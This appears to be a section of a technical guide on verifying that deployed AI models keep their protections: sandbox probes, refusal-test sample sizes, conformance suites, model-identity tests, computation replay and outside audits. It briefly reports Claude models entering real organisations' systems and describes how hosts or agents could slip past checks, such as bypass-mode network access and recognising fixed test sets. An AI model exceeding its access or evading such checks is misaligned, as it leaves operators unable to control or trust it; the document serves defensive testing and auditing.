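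| Create a file in the project folder | Succeeds | A failure here suggests that the other write failed for an unrelated reason |
| Connect to a company test server that isn't on the allowed list | Fails | The server was down |
| Read a masked file that holds a dummy credential | Shows a placeholder on Linux; fails on macOS | The tester expects the same result on both systems |

The network probe must also use the same permission mode as the deployed agent. In the mode that bypasses permissions, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands reach hosts that aren't on the allowed list, unless an administrator or user has turned on one of two stricter settings. Hosts on the forbidden list stay blocked. If a security team ran the probe in the ordinary mode and declined the connection, the test would pass, even though an unattended agent in bypass mode could connect to the same server.

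A similar probe can show whether requests pass through an online content filter. The company adds a harmless made-up phrase to the filter's list of blocked terms and regularly sends it from the live application. If the answer comes back normally, either the requests aren't going through the filter or the filter isn't working. Measuring how well the classifier recognises real harm requires a statistical test, because blocking the phrase doesn't show this.

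Probes are most useful at three times:

- **At start-up.** Claude Code checks for its required packages when it starts, but a package can be present and still not work, as happens with bubblewrap in some containers. A probe tests the protection itself.
- **After a change.** This includes updates to the operating system, the agent and the container image, as well as edits to the settings.
- **On a schedule.** This catches changes that nobody announced. If a protection fails at a random time, a daily probe will find the failure after 12 hours on average, and a weekly probe after three and a half days.

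Even 12 hours is a long time for an agent that can delete a database in seconds. Such an agent needs a probe before every session and a setting that stops it if the sandbox is unavailable.

The security team should treat a missing result as a failure. Otherwise a laptop on which the probe never runs will look the same as one that passes. Some probes will fail for unrelated reasons, and if 0.5% of daily probes on 1,000 machines do, the team will get five false alerts a day. Repeating a failed probe once before raising an alert would reduce this to about one every 40 days, provided the causes are brief and independent.

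### How many prompts does a refusal test need?

A tester who wants to compare two engines has to decide how small a difference matters. Suppose a model complies with 30% of harmful prompts on one engine and 39% on another, a gap about as large as the 8.9 points that Pape and colleagues found between engines. The tester sends different prompts to each engine and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The tester also accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With compliance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of prompts for each engine is approximately

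$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.238)}{0.09^2} \approx 430.$$

Detecting a smaller gap takes far more prompts, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. A tester would need about 4,700 prompts per engine to reliably detect the 2.9-point gap between transformers and vLLM in jailbreaks of DeepSeek's small reasoning model.

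Sending the same prompts to both engines usually reduces the number. Some prompts are easy to refuse and others are hard, and with different prompts, one engine may happen to get more of the hard ones. With the same prompts, this can't happen, and only the prompts whose results change carry information about the difference. If a share $c$ of prompts change result and the compliance rates differ by $d$, the tester needs about

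$$n = \frac{7.85\,(c - d^2)}{d^2}$$

prompts. Suppose 12% of prompts change from refusal to compliance and 3% change the other way, so that $c$ is 0.15 and $d$ is 0.09. About 140 prompts are then enough. Even if 27% changed, which is the share of mathematics answers that differed between transformers and Ollama for the DeepSeek model, about 250 would do. If the results on the two engines were completely unrelated, 45.6% of prompts would change and the formula would give 430 again, so pairing would save nothing.

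Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each test item as well as the average, so that paired comparisons are possible. An integrator could then run the developer's prompts on its own engine and compare the answers one by one. With only the developer's average, it would have to use the weaker, unpaired comparison.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that two engines are equally safe. If 30% of prompts succeed on each engine in an unpaired test with 430 prompts, the true rates could still differ by about 6 percentage points. A company that wants to claim "no more than 2 points worse" needs a larger test designed for that claim.

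Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. If a developer compares 20 equally safe combinations with a reference at the 5% level, on average one will look different by chance. Repeating the test with new prompts on any combination that stands out will usually show whether the difference is real.

### Conformance suites for hosted models

A customer who reaches a model through another company's API can't install a probe on the server or look up the engine's settings. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes the host could make without the customer noticing: using a smaller model when the service is busy, compressing the weights, shortening the context, reducing the reasoning budget, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. Each of these saves the host money.

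Developers of open-weight models have begun to publish conformance suites, which are sets of tests that check whether a host runs the model correctly. Moonshot AI describes the suite for its Kimi models in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The company had investigated complaints about poor benchmark scores and traced many of them to wrong settings for choosing tokens, such as the temperature. But it also found differences between its own API and other hosts that settings didn't explain. The suite has six parts:

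| Check | Fault it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Limits on the API's settings | The host ignores or alters the required temperature and top-p |
| Reading text in images | Basic faults in image handling, found in five minutes |
| Questions about varied images | Faults in how the host prepares images for the model |
| Competition mathematics with long answers | Cache errors and damage from compression that short tests hide |
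| Tool calls | The model calls tools at the wrong times or in an invalid format |
| Programming tasks for agents | Faults that appear over a whole task |

A host must pass the check on settings before it can move on to the benchmarks. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tool-call check replays Moonshot's own prompts and compares the host's responses with a stored baseline from the official API. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report that some hosts of Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference on tool-call statistics. The result can depend on the model's own files as well as the host's software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running the check on the vLLM engine and advises readers to use copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates.

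OpenAI offers a simpler compatibility test for its gpt-oss models. A host should have no invalid requests and score over 90% on two measures of tool use. One measure counts a task as passed if any of several attempts succeeds, and the other requires all of them to succeed. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) describes the test as largely a smoke test, which finds major faults but doesn't guarantee that the model runs accurately. It recommends also running benchmarks in mathematics, science and health and comparing the scores with OpenAI's.

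Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, points out that a conformance suite would be easy to build if models always gave the same answer. Because they don't, a suite has to repeat its questions, which adds computing time. Kimi's full suite takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, or about 240 GPU-hours.

Neither Kimi's six-part suite nor OpenAI's compatibility test checks refusals. Kadadekar found that a compressed model can keep its scores on ordinary tasks while refusing much less often. A host could therefore pass these suites with a less safe version. The developers could fix this by adding harmful requests and the official model's response to each. They would have to change some of the requests regularly, because a dishonest host could recognise a fixed set and handle it differently.

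### Is this the same model?

A customer can also test statistically whether two services run the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test that uses only the text of answers. It compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy given the same prompts, and measures whether they differ by more than chance would explain. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers inconsistent with Meta's published weights. However, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *From Models to Services* that the test's median power was 77.4%, so in a typical case it would miss a real difference more than a fifth of the time.

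*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses much shorter answers. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. He gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, which produced 40 distributions of answers for each model. He then measured the average distance between two sets of distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

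| Comparison | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the answers from one model | 0.140 |
| The same model at two hosts | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

An auditor accepts a service's claim if the distance from a trusted reference is below a threshold. With all 40 distributions, Bruckner could set the threshold so that the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With 16 distributions and 240 short questions, the error rate was 9.5%, and the audit cost at most a few cents.

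These error rates are too high for a single result to justify an accusation. Suppose an auditor tests 100 services, 10 of which run the wrong model. At an error rate of 7.3%, the test would flag about nine of those 10 and about seven of the 90 that run the right model, so nearly half of the flags would be wrong.

Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. In 10 of them, the two hosts' answers differed more than those from the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. He doesn't accuse the hosts of fraud, because updated weights or openly permitted compression could explain the difference.

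The test is also less suited to checking safety than to detecting fraud. Bruckner measured errors by comparing different models, so the 7.3% doesn't show how often the test would detect a compressed version of the right model. He excluded refusals so that changes to a service's safety filters wouldn't affect the result, so a service could still match its reference after its host had removed a filter. He also excluded models that must reason before they answer, which leaves out many of the most capable ones.

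### Replaying the calculation

An auditor who has the model's weights can check the calculation more directly. In Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, the host and the auditor use the same random seed. Many inference engines choose the next token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The shared seed makes the noise identical, so the auditor should get the same token unless the scores differ.

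Rounding makes the scores differ slightly even when the host is honest. The auditor therefore measures the size of each disagreement:

$$\delta = (\ell_a + T g_a) - (\ell_h + T g_h),$$

where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_h$ are the auditor's scores for its own token and the host's token, $g_a$ and $g_h$ are the noise added to them, and $T$ is the temperature. If both chose the same token, $\delta$ is zero. If the totals are 14.20 and 14.19, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. Frequent gaps of 1 or 2 would suggest a different model or different settings. The auditor averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from setups known to be honest.

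More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest setups. The method separated a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, about a page of text. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Replaying is faster than generating because the auditor can process the whole finished answer at once.

Results were less clear when the auditor accepted several honest setups. With one of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the test could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, because answers from different chips already varied about as much. Running the same model on Hugging Face's software also changed its behavior as much as using an 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main comparison and say that users must decide which differences to accept. For a safety claim, a sensible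 rule is to accept only setups on which someone has also tested refusals.

Token-DiFR has three limits. It requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude, although Anthropic could use it on its own servers. It also requires the host to let customers set the seed and to disclose how it chooses tokens. Customers can avoid this second requirement by testing at temperature 0, which involves no noise, but a dishonest host could run the correct model only for those requests. Finally, Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

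A related method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens. It requires the host to send a compressed record of the model's internal values with each answer. The method verifies the main calculation but not how the host chose the tokens.

Cryptographic proofs could let an auditor check a model's computation without having its weights. So far they have been far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would take about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* proposes proofs for closed models in normal production. The host would commit in advance to its weights, number formats and hidden prompts. It would then prove that nearly all of the computation matched those commitments, without revealing what it had committed to.

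All these methods except tests at temperature 0 need the host's cooperation. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers couldn't on their own adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider. Large customers could ask for seeds or proofs in their contracts. But even perfect verification shows only that the host ran the agreed model, and the replay will match exactly even if that model complies with harmful requests.

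### What can an outside auditor inspect?

An auditor can read policies and test reports, inspect settings and logs, interview staff, and run probes on live machines. Only the probes show directly whether a protection works where people use it.

Sampling machines by type greatly reduces the number an auditor has to probe. In the fleet of 1,000 machines described earlier, 40 of the 200 Linux machines lacked a package that the sandbox needs. An auditor who probed 25 machines chosen at random from the whole fleet would have a 36% chance of missing all 40. The auditor would need to probe about 70 random machines for a 95% chance of finding at least one, but only 13 if they sampled the Linux machines separately.

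If the company already probes every machine, the auditor can test the alerts instead. With the security team's permission, the auditor turns off the sandbox on a spare machine and checks whether an alert arrives. This tests the probe, the reporting and the people who respond.

Anthropic's agreement with METR shows how much access an investigator can get. METR is to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Such access matters because, in an earlier review, METR's reviewers became more critical of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples withheld from the public. But the access Anthropic describes doesn't include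 tests of the products as customers run them, only records and people, so the investigation could explain the incidents well without checking any customer's environment.

Governments are also starting to ask for audits. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

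A duty to audit a developer doesn't in itself require anyone to check the environments where customers use its model. An auditor could thoroughly examine the developer's safety policies and servers but miss a bank that runs its agent in a misconfigured container. Customers should therefore ask which products, hosts and settings an audit covered, and whether the auditor ran tests on them. Existing rules offer customers little help with hosted models. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers, from the customer's side, whether a service delivers the model the customer pays for.

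### Where to spend the effort

The cost of generating answers rarely prevents testing. Suppose a developer sends 430 prompts to each of 20 combinations of chip, engine and platform. If each of the 8,600 answers is 500 tokens long, the total is 4.3 million tokens, which would cost roughly $10 to $20 at typical prices of a few dollars per million. Having a person check a tenth of the answers, at one minute each, would take more than 14 hours. Setting up the 20 combinations would probably take even longer.

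Adding a second hosting provider to save a little money may not be worth it for an integrator that then has to test both.

Testing effort should depend on how much harm a missing protection could do. For an assistant that summarises public documents, a probe after each update and a refusal test when the model changes are probably enough. An agent that can move money or read medical records justifies probes before every session, a paired refusal test after every change of engine or precision, and an outside auditor with access to the live system. Where one failure would be catastrophic, a statistical test of practical size can't show that the risk is low enough. Even if 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, so the company needs a hard limit that it can probe.
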